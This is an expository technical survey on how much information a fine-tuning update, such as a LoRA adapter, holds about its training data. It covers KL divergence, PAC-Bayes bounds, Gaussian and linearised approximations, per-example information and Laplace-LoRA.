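# Mutual information between fine-tuning updates and training data: Gaussian approximations, PAC-Bayes bounds and compression

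## What it means for a fine-tuning update to contain information about its data

Fine-tuning is the continued training of a machine-learning model on a new and usually much smaller dataset. A developer starts with a neural network pretrained on general data and trains it a little further on, say, radiology reports or customer emails sorted by urgency. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Let $w_0$ be the pretrained weights, $D$ the fine-tuning dataset and $w$ the weights after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning update is the difference $\Delta = w - w_0$. Anyone who has $w_0$ can compute $w$ from $\Delta$ or $\Delta$ from $w$, so given $w_0$, both contain the same information about $D$.

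A fine-tuning update depends on its training data, so a person who inspects the update can in principle learn something about the data. Information theory gives a way to measure how much, in bits. One reason to measure this is privacy. As Tan, Du and Feng (2026) point out in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, people publish the results of fine-tuning as files, but the owners of the underlying data (clinical notes, customer conversations, proprietary code) often would not publish it. The number of bits that such a file holds about its data limits what publishing the file can expose.

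An older reason to measure this information comes from statistics. A developer can compute a model's error on the training data but not its error on new data. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. If the weights $w$ were chosen independently of the training data $D$, the gap would average zero. The average gap therefore comes entirely from the dependence of $w$ on $D$, which information theory can measure. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the two families of theorems that use this dependence to bound the gap: PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold with high probability over the draw of the data, and mutual-information bounds, which hold on average.

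Many updates today take the form of a LoRA adapter ("low-rank adaptation"). The weights of a network come in matrices, and LoRA freezes each pretrained matrix $W$, with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and replaces it by

$$W + \frac{a}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, $r$ is a small number called the rank, and $a$ is a fixed scale. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together hold $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and rank 16 that makes 131,072 trainable parameters in place of 16.8 million. The method's original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, with quality on a par with full fine-tuning or better on the models it compared. The design rests on a hypothesis, which *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) traces to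 earlier work on over-parameterised models: that the change a network needs for a new task has low rank to begin with.

### Entropy, KL divergence, mutual information and description length

The entropy of a random quantity $X$, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, is the average number of bits that the best possible code uses to record a draw of $X$. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because long runs of heads compress well.

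An optimal code for a distribution $q$ spends $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits on the outcome $x$. If the outcomes really come from a different distribution $p$, the code wastes space, and the average waste is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is never negative, is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and is not symmetric. It is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under $p$ but zero probability under $q$, because a code designed for $q$ has no codeword for that outcome.

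The mutual information between weights and dataset is an average of such divergences. Take the distribution of weights that training produces from one particular dataset, $p(w|D)$, and compare it with the distribution of weights over all the datasets that might have turned up, $p(w)$:

$$I(w;D) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(w|D)\,\|\,p(w))\big] = H(D) - H(D|w).$$

Here $H(D|w)$ is the uncertainty about the dataset that remains after seeing the weights. Theorems mostly use natural logarithms, which give the same quantities in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

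For example, suppose the dataset consists of three labels, each a fair coin flip. There are eight equally likely datasets, so $H(D) = 3$ bits. Fine-tuning sets a single switch in the model to the majority label. Four datasets share each majority label, so someone who reads the switch still has 2 bits of uncertainty about the dataset, and $I(w;D) = 1$ bit. If training is noisy and sets the switch to the majority label only nine times in ten, the mutual information drops to $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

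Description length brings in the model's usefulness. Imagine a sender who must transmit $N$ labels to a receiver who already has the inputs and the pretrained model. Sending them outright costs $N\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|$ bits, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels: 1,000 bits for 1,000 yes-or-no answers. The sender could instead transmit a fine-tuning update first and then the labels in a code built from the fine-tuned model's predictions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) writes this two-part cost as $L(M) + L(D|M)$, the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. The second part is simply the training loss, since the usual loss for a classifier or language model is the sum of $-\log p(\text{label})$. (A prequential code avoids sending the model at all, because the receiver retrains it on the labels that have already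 arrived.)

An update reflects learning rather than memorising if it reduces the loss by more nats than it takes to describe the update. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) works through the case of randomly assigned labels. The loss plus the length of the model's description stays at about $N\log|\mathcal{Y}|$ whatever the sender does, because each nat removed from the loss adds a nat to the description. When the labels follow a pattern, the loss at first falls much faster than the description grows. The two change one for one only after the model has captured the shared structure.

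### The KL divergence as a price for weights

The code in the two-part scheme needs a prior, $P(w)$, which is a distribution over weights fixed before seeing the sample. The posterior, $Q(w|D)$, is a distribution over weights chosen after seeing the sample. Unlike in Bayesian inference, the prior need not express anyone's belief, and the posterior need not follow from it by Bayes' rule. To avoid confusion, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) call them the "pre-distribution" and "post-distribution" in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*.

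A posterior $Q$ spread over many possible weights takes fewer bits to transmit than a single point, because the sender only needs to convey some sample from it and not exact values. Achille and colleagues recall a 1993 result of Hinton and Van Camp that the expected loss under $Q$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the code length for sending the labels and the weights together. This justifies treating the KL divergence as a code length for the weights, provided the sender encodes them jointly with the data. They also acknowledge that, for typical deep networks, describing the millions of weights takes far more bits than describing the labels.

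Gaussian distributions are popular because the KL divergence between them has a closed form. For a prior with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and a posterior with mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, both over $k$ weights,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma_1) + (\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0) - k + \ln\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma_1}\Big]\ \text{nats}.$$

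The trace term grows as the posterior widens relative to the prior. The quadratic term is the squared distance between the two means, measured in units of the prior's standard deviation. If the prior is centred on the pretrained weights, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the fine-tuning update, and if the prior also has the same variance $\lambda^2$ in every direction, the term becomes $\|\Delta\|^2/\lambda^2$. The logarithm compares the volume of the prior with the volume of the posterior, so it grows as the posterior narrows. The $-k$ makes the total zero when the two distributions coincide.

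The precision term is usually the largest part of the KL divergence. For example, if a weight's prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and fine-tuning moves the mean by 0.05 and leaves a posterior standard deviation of 0.01, the terms are 0.01 for spread, 0.25 for movement, $-1$, and $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ for precision. Half their sum is 1.93 nats, or 2.8 bits. Moving the weight half as far would reduce this by 0.09 nats. If the model worked just as well with a posterior standard deviation of 0.05, the KL divergence would fall to 0.44 nats. Such reductions add up over a few million weights, which is why much of the work on this subject looks for directions in which the weights can be less precise without making the model worse.

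A full covariance matrix is infeasible for a network with millions of weights, because its number of entries is the square of the number of weights. Practical calculations therefore often use only the diagonal, or a single variance for all the weights.

### Why mutual information is the smallest average KL divergence

The KL divergence depends on a prior that somebody chose, whereas the mutual information depends only on the training procedure and the source of the data. A short calculation connects them. Let $\bar Q(w) = \mathbb{E}_D[Q(w|D)]$ be the average posterior, the distribution of weights someone would see after fine-tuning on many fresh datasets from the same source. Multiply and divide by it inside the logarithm:

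$$\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}(Q(w|D)\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_D\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q(w|D)}\Big[\log\frac{Q(w|D)}{\bar Q(w)} + \log\frac{\bar Q(w)}{P(w)}\Big].$$

The average of the left-hand logarithm is the mutual information, by definition. The right-hand logarithm does not involve $D$ except through $w$, so averaging over datasets and then over weights is the same as drawing $w$ from $\bar Q$, and the result is another KL divergence:

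$$\mathbb{E}_D\,\mathrm{KL}(Q(w|D)\,\|\,P) = I(w;D) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\,\|\,P).$$

Since the last term cannot be negative, the average KL is at least $I(w;D)$ for every prior, with equality when $P = \bar Q$.

In the example of the switch with three labels, a prior that gives 0 and 1 equal weight matches the average posterior, so the average KL equals the mutual information, 0.53 bits. If the sender's prior instead gives 0 a probability of 0.8, the KL is 0.05 bits for a dataset with mostly 0s and 1.65 bits for one with mostly 1s, which averages to 0.85 bits. The excess of 0.32 bits over the mutual information is the divergence between an even split and the 80/20 prior. The KL for the dataset with mostly 0s can be far below the mutual information because the inequality constrains only the average.

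The identity appears in several works. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, observed that the ideal prior is the average posterior and that the complexity term then becomes the mutual information, but that nobody can use this prior because the distribution of the data is unknown. Hellström and colleagues give the identity in a rearranged form, as the "golden formula" of information theory. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), Alquier notes that mutual-information bounds are KL bounds with the prior chosen optimally.

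The obstacle Catoni named is severe in practice. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its reports has one dataset and one update. To estimate $\bar Q$, it would need thousands more collections of 5,000 reports from the same source, a fine-tuning run on each, and a density estimate in a space with millions of dimensions. People instead compute the KL divergence from a convenient prior, usually a Gaussian. Averaged over datasets, this divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information, but the gap between the two is unknown. If the average is ten million nats, the mutual information could be anywhere from ten million nats down to ten or fewer.

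### Deterministic training

All of this assumes that training maps a dataset to a probability distribution over weights. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a single set of weights, and repeating it with the same data, example order and random seed produces the same set again, apart from differences caused by hardware. Mutual information is poorly behaved when training is deterministic in this way.

The mutual information $I(w;D)$ between a learner's output $w$ and its training data $D$ can be infinite when the data are continuous. Hellström and colleagues give a simple example, a learner that receives $n$ draws from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and returns their average. Its generalisation gap under squared error is $2\sigma^2/n$, which is tiny for a large sample. But $I(w;D) = \infty$, because the average is a real number computed exactly from the data, and each further decimal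 place narrows down which sample produced it. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, prove a general version. If one variable is a function of another and its distribution has a continuous part, the mutual information between them is infinite, however much the function scrambles its input. For example, the map that multiplies $x$ by 100 and drops the whole-number part discards two decimal places, but the mutual information between its input and output is still infinite, just as it is for a map that discards nothing.

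Computers store weights with finite precision, so the mutual information is always finite in practice. According to *GILBO* (2018), converting a real number between $-1$ and $1$ to the standard 32-bit format preserves 26 bits of information about it. But the finite value is hardly more useful than an infinite one. If any two different datasets lead to different weights, even in the last digit, then the weights identify the dataset, $H(D|w)$ is zero, and $I(w;D)$ equals the full entropy of the data, including the entropy of any typing errors. In the example with three labels, replacing the switch with a decimal number whose sixth digit differs across the eight datasets raises the mutual information from 1 bit to 3, although the model's behaviour still depends only on the majority label.

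Randomly shuffling the examples need not reduce the mutual information much. Suppose all the randomness comes from a 64-bit seed, and that for any given seed, different datasets give different weights. The weights and the seed together then determine the dataset, so the weights alone leave at most 64 bits of uncertainty about it. The mutual information is therefore within 64 bits of the entropy of the data.

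Researchers have three ways out: add noise to the weights, round them, or count only what changes the model's predictions.

Noise spreads the single point into a distribution and makes the mutual information finite, but the value may then depend mainly on the amount of noise. Bian and Bollt show this for maps that multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number $d$ and keep only the fractional part. With uniform noise of amplitude $\epsilon$, the mutual information is $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which depends on the noise but not on $d$. The source of the noise therefore matters. The noise level is a property of the training procedure if the algorithm injects the noise, but it is the analyst's choice if the analyst adds the noise afterwards. In the second case, a guarantee derived this way covers the noisy network, not the one the developer meant to deploy.

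Rounding replaces each weight with the nearest point on a grid, leaving finitely many possible updates in any fixed range. Bian and Bollt prefer this approach. When they round both input and output to a grid of spacing $\delta$, the same maps give $\ln(1/\delta) - \ln d$ for uniform inputs, which does fall as the map scrambles more. Their formula for general maps is a conjecture with numerical support. The value still depends on the grid, and a fine enough grid raises it to the full entropy of the data. Rounding also makes the link to compression literal, because the KL divergence for a posterior concentrated on one rounded point $w$ is $-\log P(w)$, the length of that point's codeword. Catoni constructs a prior that encodes the sign, order of magnitude and binary digits of every weight. A weight near 0.01, written with seven binary digits after the leading one, takes about 21 bits under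 this prior.

A more direct measure counts only the information that affects predictions. Achille and colleagues perturb the weights and observe the loss. By this definition, weights that can be changed at random without raising the loss contain no information about the task, however much disk space they take up. In a LoRA adapter, the factors $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ give the same update as $B$ and $A$ for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$, as *W2T* (2026) stresses, so two files can differ in every stored number and still define the same model.

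One can also measure the effect on predictions as a reduction in code length. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures this reduction in bits for two kinds of memory, examples placed in a language model's context and a fine-tuning update. The average reduction equals the information that the memory stores, plus the gain from correcting a model whose starting predictions were off, minus whatever the model fails to decode from the memory. A fall in loss can therefore overstate the stored information, because some of the fall may come from correcting a general miscalibration, which takes very little knowledge of the particular dataset.

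### Two ceilings, and the place of the pretrained weights

Two simple limits hold whatever the training procedure. The update cannot contain more information about the data than there is in the data:

$$I(w;D) \le H(D).$$

Nor can it contain more than fits in the file that stores it. The entropy of the weights is at most the logarithm of the number of different updates that the format can represent,

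$$I(w;D) \le H(w) \le \log_2(\text{number of possible updates}),$$

and for a file of fixed size this is the number of bits in the file. Hellström and colleagues use the same step to bound learners that choose from a finite list. Adding noise afterwards cannot break either limit, since noise creates no knowledge of the data.

Either the update's file size or the information in its training data can set the lower limit. A rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, at 16 bits per parameter, takes up about 2.1 million bits. If the training data are 1,000 documents with yes-or-no labels, the labels hold at most 1,000 bits given the documents, so they set the lower limit. With a billion words of training text, the file size does. If a program fixed in advance compresses the updates losslessly, their average compressed length gives a still lower limit on $H(w)$. Adapters actually store much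 less information than their file size allows. Tan and colleagues measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter in adapters trained to memorise as much as possible.

The sender and receiver both have the pretrained weights $w_0$, so the code need not describe them, and the ceiling set by file size applies only to the update. With the reduction that *LoRA* reported for GPT-3, the update is about 17.5 million numbers instead of 175 billion. Strictly, the quantity of interest is the conditional mutual information $I(w;D\,|\,w_0)$, the information about the fine-tuning data that the new weights add for someone who already has the old ones. The prior may depend on $w_0$ in any way, so it can be centred there.

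The theory closely parallels methods that split one dataset in two. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) lets the prior depend on the first part of a sample and shows that, with the best such prior, the average KL becomes the mutual information between the weights and the remaining examples, given the first part. In fine-tuning, the pretraining data corresponds to the first part, on a vastly larger scale. However, a bound of this kind evaluates the error only on examples that were not used to choose the prior. If the fine-tuning examples were already in the pretraining data, a prior centred on $w_0$ was in effect chosen using them. The update may then be small and take few bits to encode, but the usual guarantees about new data no longer follow.

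## Linear regression with Gaussian noise: where the formulas are exact

For most models nobody can compute the mutual information between an update and its data exactly. Linear regression with Gaussian noise is an exception. Suppose a pretrained linear model predicts $x^\top w_0$ for an input $x$ made up of $k$ numbers, and a new task calls for the weights $w_0 + \Delta^*$. The true update $\Delta^*$ has the prior $N(0, \tau^2 I)$, so each of its components typically has size $\tau$. The fine-tuning data consist of $n$ inputs, which form the rows of a matrix $X$, and $n$ labels $y$, each equal to the correct prediction plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting the pretrained model's predictions from the labels leaves

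$$r = X\Delta^* + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of an update $\Delta$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|r - X\Delta\|^2/2\sigma^2 - \|\Delta\|^2/2\tau^2)$. The exponent is quadratic in $\Delta$, so the posterior is Gaussian, and completing the square gives its covariance and mean:

$$\Sigma = \Big(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\Sigma X^\top r}{\sigma^2}.$$

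The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of $\det(2\pi e\Sigma)$. The information that the labels give about the update is the drop in entropy from prior to posterior:

$$I(\Delta^*; y\,|\,X) = \tfrac12\log\frac{\det(\tau^2 I)}{\det\Sigma} = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\Big(1 + \frac{\tau^2 s_i}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. Each measures how strongly the predictions on the training inputs respond when the weights move along the corresponding eigenvector.

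This is the information the labels contain about the true update, whereas the question is how much a trained update contains about the labels. The two are equal if training returns a random sample from the posterior, because that sample and the labels have the same joint distribution as $\Delta^*$ and the labels. Training returns such a sample if it starts from a random draw from the prior, adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels, and minimises the squared error plus $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ times the squared distance from the starting point. Ordinary regression with the same penalty returns the posterior mean $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is a continuous function of the labels, its mutual information with them is infinite, as it was for the average of $n$ draws in the previous section.

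Catoni noted that the ideal prior normally can't be used, but it is available here. The average of the posteriors over datasets is the original prior, $N(0, \tau^2 I)$, so the average KL divergence from this prior equals the mutual information. In the Gaussian KL formula, the spread and movement terms together average to $k$ and cancel the $-k$, which leaves only the logarithm of the ratio of the prior's volume to the posterior's.

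With $\tau = \sigma = 1$, a direction with $s = 100$ contributes $\tfrac12\log_2 101 = 3.33$ bits. The posterior in that direction is about a tenth as wide as the prior, and picking one of ten equal cells takes about 3.3 bits. A direction with $s = 0.01$ contributes only 0.007 bits. A model with a thousand directions, ten with $s = 100$ and 990 with $s = 0.01$, holds $33.3 + 7.1 \approx 40$ bits about its labels. If all thousand directions had $s = 100$, it would hold about 3,300. At 16 bits per weight, storing either update takes 16,000 bits.

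### Effective dimension and the (k/2) log n rule

The parameter count is the same in both of these models, so it cannot explain the difference. The effective dimension does better. It counts each direction by the share of its posterior precision that comes from the data:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{s_i}{s_i + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

A strong direction counts as nearly 1 and a weak one as nearly 0. In the example, the ten strong directions contribute 9.9 and the 990 weak ones contribute 9.8, for a total of 19.7. Many weak directions can add as much to the count as a few strong ones, even though they hold far less of the information.

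The generalisation gap also depends on the effective dimension. The posterior mean's average squared error on fresh labels for the same inputs exceeds its training error by $2\sigma^2 d_{\text{eff}}/n$. A learner that returns the average of its data has one effective dimension, so its gap is $2\sigma^2/n$.

Differentiating the information formula gives another reading. If more data of the same kind arrive, every $s_i$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the information grows at a rate of $d_{\text{eff}}/2$ bits per doubling of the dataset. Once every direction is strong, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $k$. Writing $s_i = n\lambda_i$ then gives

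$$I \approx \frac{k}{2}\log n + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\tau^2\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}.$$

Only the first term depends on $n$. The standard error of an estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the data halves it and determines one more binary digit of each parameter.

The same growth holds for regular models, meaning smooth models with a single best setting of the weights near which every change of the weights alters the predictions. With enough data the posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance $(nF)^{-1}$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for one example. (In linear regression $F$ is $X^\top X/n\sigma^2$.) Subtracting the entropy of that Gaussian from the entropy $h(w)$ of the prior gives

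$$I \approx \frac{k}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi e} + h(w) + \frac12\mathbb{E}\log\det F.$$

This rule applies only when there are many more examples than parameters, and fine-tuning usually has more parameters than examples. For the rank-16 LoRA adapter of the previous section, with 131,072 parameters and 5,000 examples, $(k/2)\log_2 n$ is about 805,000 bits. If the labels are yes-or-no answers, they contain at most 5,000 bits.

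### When a network inherits the result

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but close to the pretrained weights it may nearly be. Its first-order expansion is

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)^\top\Delta,$$

which is a linear model whose input is the gradient $\nabla f(x; w_0)$. Everything above then carries over, with the gradients of the training examples as the rows of $X$. The non-zero eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ are also those of $XX^\top$, an $n \times n$ matrix that holds the inner products between the examples' gradients. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel, and it makes the calculation feasible for a large network. With one output per example, 32 examples have at most 32 non-zero eigenvalues, however many billions of weights the model has.

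Two of the four conditions are that the update is small enough for the expansion to hold and that the label noise is close to Gaussian. Class labels can violate the noise condition badly. For a single training example with a squared gradient norm of 100, the formula with $\tau = \sigma = 1$ gives 3.33 bits, but a yes-or-no label cannot contain more than one bit.

In linear regression with exactly Gaussian noise, the posterior is Gaussian for any amount of data. With the usual classification loss, the posterior is close to Gaussian only near its peak, so the Gaussian approximation requires enough data per effective direction to keep the posterior there. It also requires the loss to have a single isolated minimum, since a Gaussian has one peak. LoRA's parameterization violates this condition because its minima form connected families of factors that all give the same update. The $(k/2)\log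 n$ rule also fails at such degenerate minima.

A Gaussian can still be useful when these conditions fail. Achille and colleagues stress that a Gaussian distribution over weights is a choice of code, and does not imply that the weights from repeated training runs would be normally distributed. The average KL divergence is still an upper bound on the mutual information between the noisy weights and the training data, though the bound may be loose.

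### Does fine-tuning stay close to linear?

The neural tangent kernel comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks with random initial weights, where training leaves the kernel unchanged. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether this theory also describes fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights. Their definition of "kernel behaviour" requires that the first-order expansion predicts the change in outputs and that the gradients stay about the same during training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label.

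On 12 of the 14 tasks, regression with the kernel of the pretrained model did about as well as fine-tuning, and 8 of those tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. With 16 examples per label, kernel regression reached 88.3% accuracy on the movie-review task SST-2, and fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent reached 89.0%. On the question-classification task TREC, kernel regression reached 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%.

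The kernel matched fine-tuning much more closely with a prompt. Malladi and colleagues turned each task into filling in a blank, so that a review might continue with "It was" and a missing word. For TREC, the prompt was just a colon. With prompts, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points on some tasks, but it trailed by up to 16 when they trained a new output layer without a prompt. They argue that a good prompt makes the task a special case of pretraining, so the model hardly has to change. They also proved that if full fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent shows kernel behaviour, LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel. For the same $\tau$ and $\sigma$, the information formula depends only on the kernel's eigenvalues, so it gives nearly the same number of bits for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, although LoRA trains far fewer parameters.

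This is weaker support for the exact formula than it looks. Malladi and colleagues counted a task as linear if the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, a threshold they set by hand. A linear model that misses nearly half of that improvement is a poor basis for counting bits. The conditions may also conflict, because more data brings the posterior closer to a Gaussian but can also move the weights further from their pretrained values. When the sample grew from 16 to 64 examples per label, the kernel fell further behind stochastic gradient descent on five of the six sentence-pair tasks, though the gap narrowed on most of the single-sentence tasks.

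A penalty can keep the update small. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from the pretrained weights, as a Gaussian prior centred there implies. For squared loss and gradient descent, they proved an upper bound on the distance between the fine-tuned network's outputs and those of its linearised version. They then trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base with the usual classification loss, at eight penalty strengths. On SST-2, the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 50$) reduced the distance moved from 2.52 to 0.29 and the distance between the two sets of outputs from 2.79 to 1.71, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. At $\lambda = 0.5$, though, where accuracy peaked at 93.0%, the outputs were 3.33 apart, further than with no penalty.

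For larger models the evidence is more indirect. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, report that their tests support the first-order approximation for small updates to language models. They also found that the gradients for a fact and for its negation pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.85. This limits what a linear update can teach, because a small step that makes the model more confident of a fact will typically make it more confident of the negation too.

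In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and found a mean weight drift below 0.011 in every group of parameters, which they take as confirmation of the linear regime. Small average drift is at best suggestive evidence, since billions of small changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. They also measured the kernel's effective rank at single token positions, defined as the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, and found values between 1.5 and 5.2 across three models. Effective rank ignores the noise level, so these low values don't show that fine-tuning stores information in only a handful of directions. For example, a kernel with one eigenvalue of 10,000 and a hundred eigenvalues of 100 has an effective rank of 2, yet with $\tau = \sigma = 1$ the update would hold about 340 bits, nearly all of them in the hundred directions with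 smaller eigenvalues.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports errors below 2% for models with 7 to 34 billion weights. Its experiments with language models expand the output around the embedding of a prompt, so these errors are probably weak evidence about changes to the weights.

The linear approximation is therefore reasonably well supported for short fine-tuning of a small model on a task close to its pretraining, but the exact formula is at best an illustration for long fine-tuning of a large model on varied text.

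### The information in a single example

The linear model also gives the information that one example adds to the rest. Let $\Sigma_-$ be the posterior covariance without the example, and let $v = x^\top\Sigma_- x$ be the remaining uncertainty about the correct prediction for its input $x$. Adding the example multiplies the determinant in the information formula by $1 + v/\sigma^2$, so it contributes

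$$\tfrac12\log\Big(1 + \frac{v}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

An example is informative if the model was still unsure about it, and duplicates share their information. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$ and an input of length 1, the first copy of an example adds 0.50 bits, the second 0.29 and the third 0.21, for a total of 1 bit. Removing any one of the three copies loses only 0.21 bits. These three individual losses sum to 0.62 bits, so the information unique to each example does not add up to the information in the dataset.

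Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, extended this idea to real networks. They begin with the KL divergence between the distributions of weights after training with and without example $i$. For deterministic training this is infinite, so they add the same Gaussian noise, with covariance $C$, to both results. The divergence becomes

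$$\tfrac12(w - w_{-i})^\top C^{-1}(w - w_{-i}),$$

where $w_{-i}$ are the weights from training without the example. Unlike the average above, this depends on the example's label, because a surprising label moves the weights further.

The value still depends on the choice of $C$. Harutyunyan and colleagues mostly measure the change in predictions, as $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$ times the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on new inputs. To first order, this is the same as choosing $C$ proportional to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which discounts weight changes that do not affect the output. Retraining without each example in turn would be very slow, so they use a linearised network with squared loss, which has a closed-form solution at every point in training. They compute the effect of each removal from the kernel, which they estimate from 2,000 randomly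 chosen weights per layer.

To check the approximation, they retrained networks on image tasks with 1,000 examples, leaving out one example at a time. The table gives the correlation between the linearised estimates and the retraining results, with and without a penalty for moving away from the initial weights.

| Network | Change in weights, no penalty | Change in predictions, no penalty | Change in weights, penalty | Change in predictions, penalty |
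|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, from scratch | 0.193 | 0.033 | −0.012 | 0.070 |
| Same network, pretrained | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.940 | 0.931 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.968 | 0.895 | 0.816 | 0.519 |

Pretraining turned a useless approximation into a good one. The penalty usually improved it further, as one would expect if it keeps the weights near their starting point, but made it worse for ResNet-50. The linearised method was about 30 times faster than influence functions, an older way to estimate the effect of removing an example.

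The scores can help find mislabelled examples and choose which training examples to remove. When Harutyunyan and colleagues gave 10% of the examples random labels, the mislabelled ones had much higher scores on average, since the network has to memorise something particular to each of them. On a task of telling handwritten 4s from 9s, removing the least informative examples barely affected test accuracy, especially when they recomputed the scores after each round of removals. Beyond 80%, though, this reduced accuracy more than removing the most informative examples did, because some of the few examples left were outliers. The scores also depend on the network. Those from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 had a correlation of only about 0.45.

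Later work on language models has kept the linearisation but mostly dropped the information measure. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) values training examples by kernel regression on the pretrained model's gradients, which avoids fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) looks for examples that degrade a model's safety. Its derivation multiplies one gradient step on an example by the difference between two sets of weights, such as those before and after fine-tuning. To first order, the product is proportional to the fall in the example's loss between the two sets. It shows whether an update moved the model towards that example, but not how many bits the example supplied.

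Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of removing a whole training task. They found that a model that allows for interactions between tasks had a 25% higher correlation with the results of retraining than one that adds up separate contributions, which fits the example of the duplicates.

### Laplace approximations for LoRA

The Gaussian posterior can also be used to estimate how uncertain a fine-tuned model should be. A Laplace approximation finds a peak of the posterior and centers a Gaussian there, with the inverse of the curvature as its covariance. In linear regression this gives the exact posterior. Fine-tuned language models tend to be badly calibrated, meaning their confidence does not match how often they are right. To address this, *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2023) applies a Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters. LoRA makes the calculation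 manageable by reducing the number of parameters, and the paper uses the method at all layers of models 100 times larger than those in earlier work.

Their method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an adapter that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods for models that handle both text and images, gives the recipe. With a prior $N(0, \lambda^{-1}I)$ over the adapter's parameters $\theta$, the approximate posterior is

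$$N\big(\theta_{\text{MLE}},\,(F + \lambda I)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\theta_{\text{MLE}}$ is the trained adapter and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for the whole dataset. The covariance is the one from linear regression, with $F$ in place of $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ and $\lambda$ in place of $1/\tau^2$. The centre differs slightly, since the exact posterior mean lies closer to the centre of the prior than the best fit does.

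Even for the adapter with 131,072 parameters, a full covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore uses a Kronecker-factored approximation, which builds the curvature for each of the matrices $A$ and $B$ from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Stored in full, these smaller matrices have about 34 million entries in total.

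To make a prediction, the method linearises the network again, this time around the trained adapter. The logits for a new input then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $J(F + \lambda I)^{-1}J^\top$, where $J$ holds the gradients of the logits. The method draws samples from this distribution, converts each to probabilities and averages them. When the samples differ, the average is less confident. This approximation requires the network to be linear only across the width of the posterior, which is a weaker assumption than linearity all the way from the pretrained weights.

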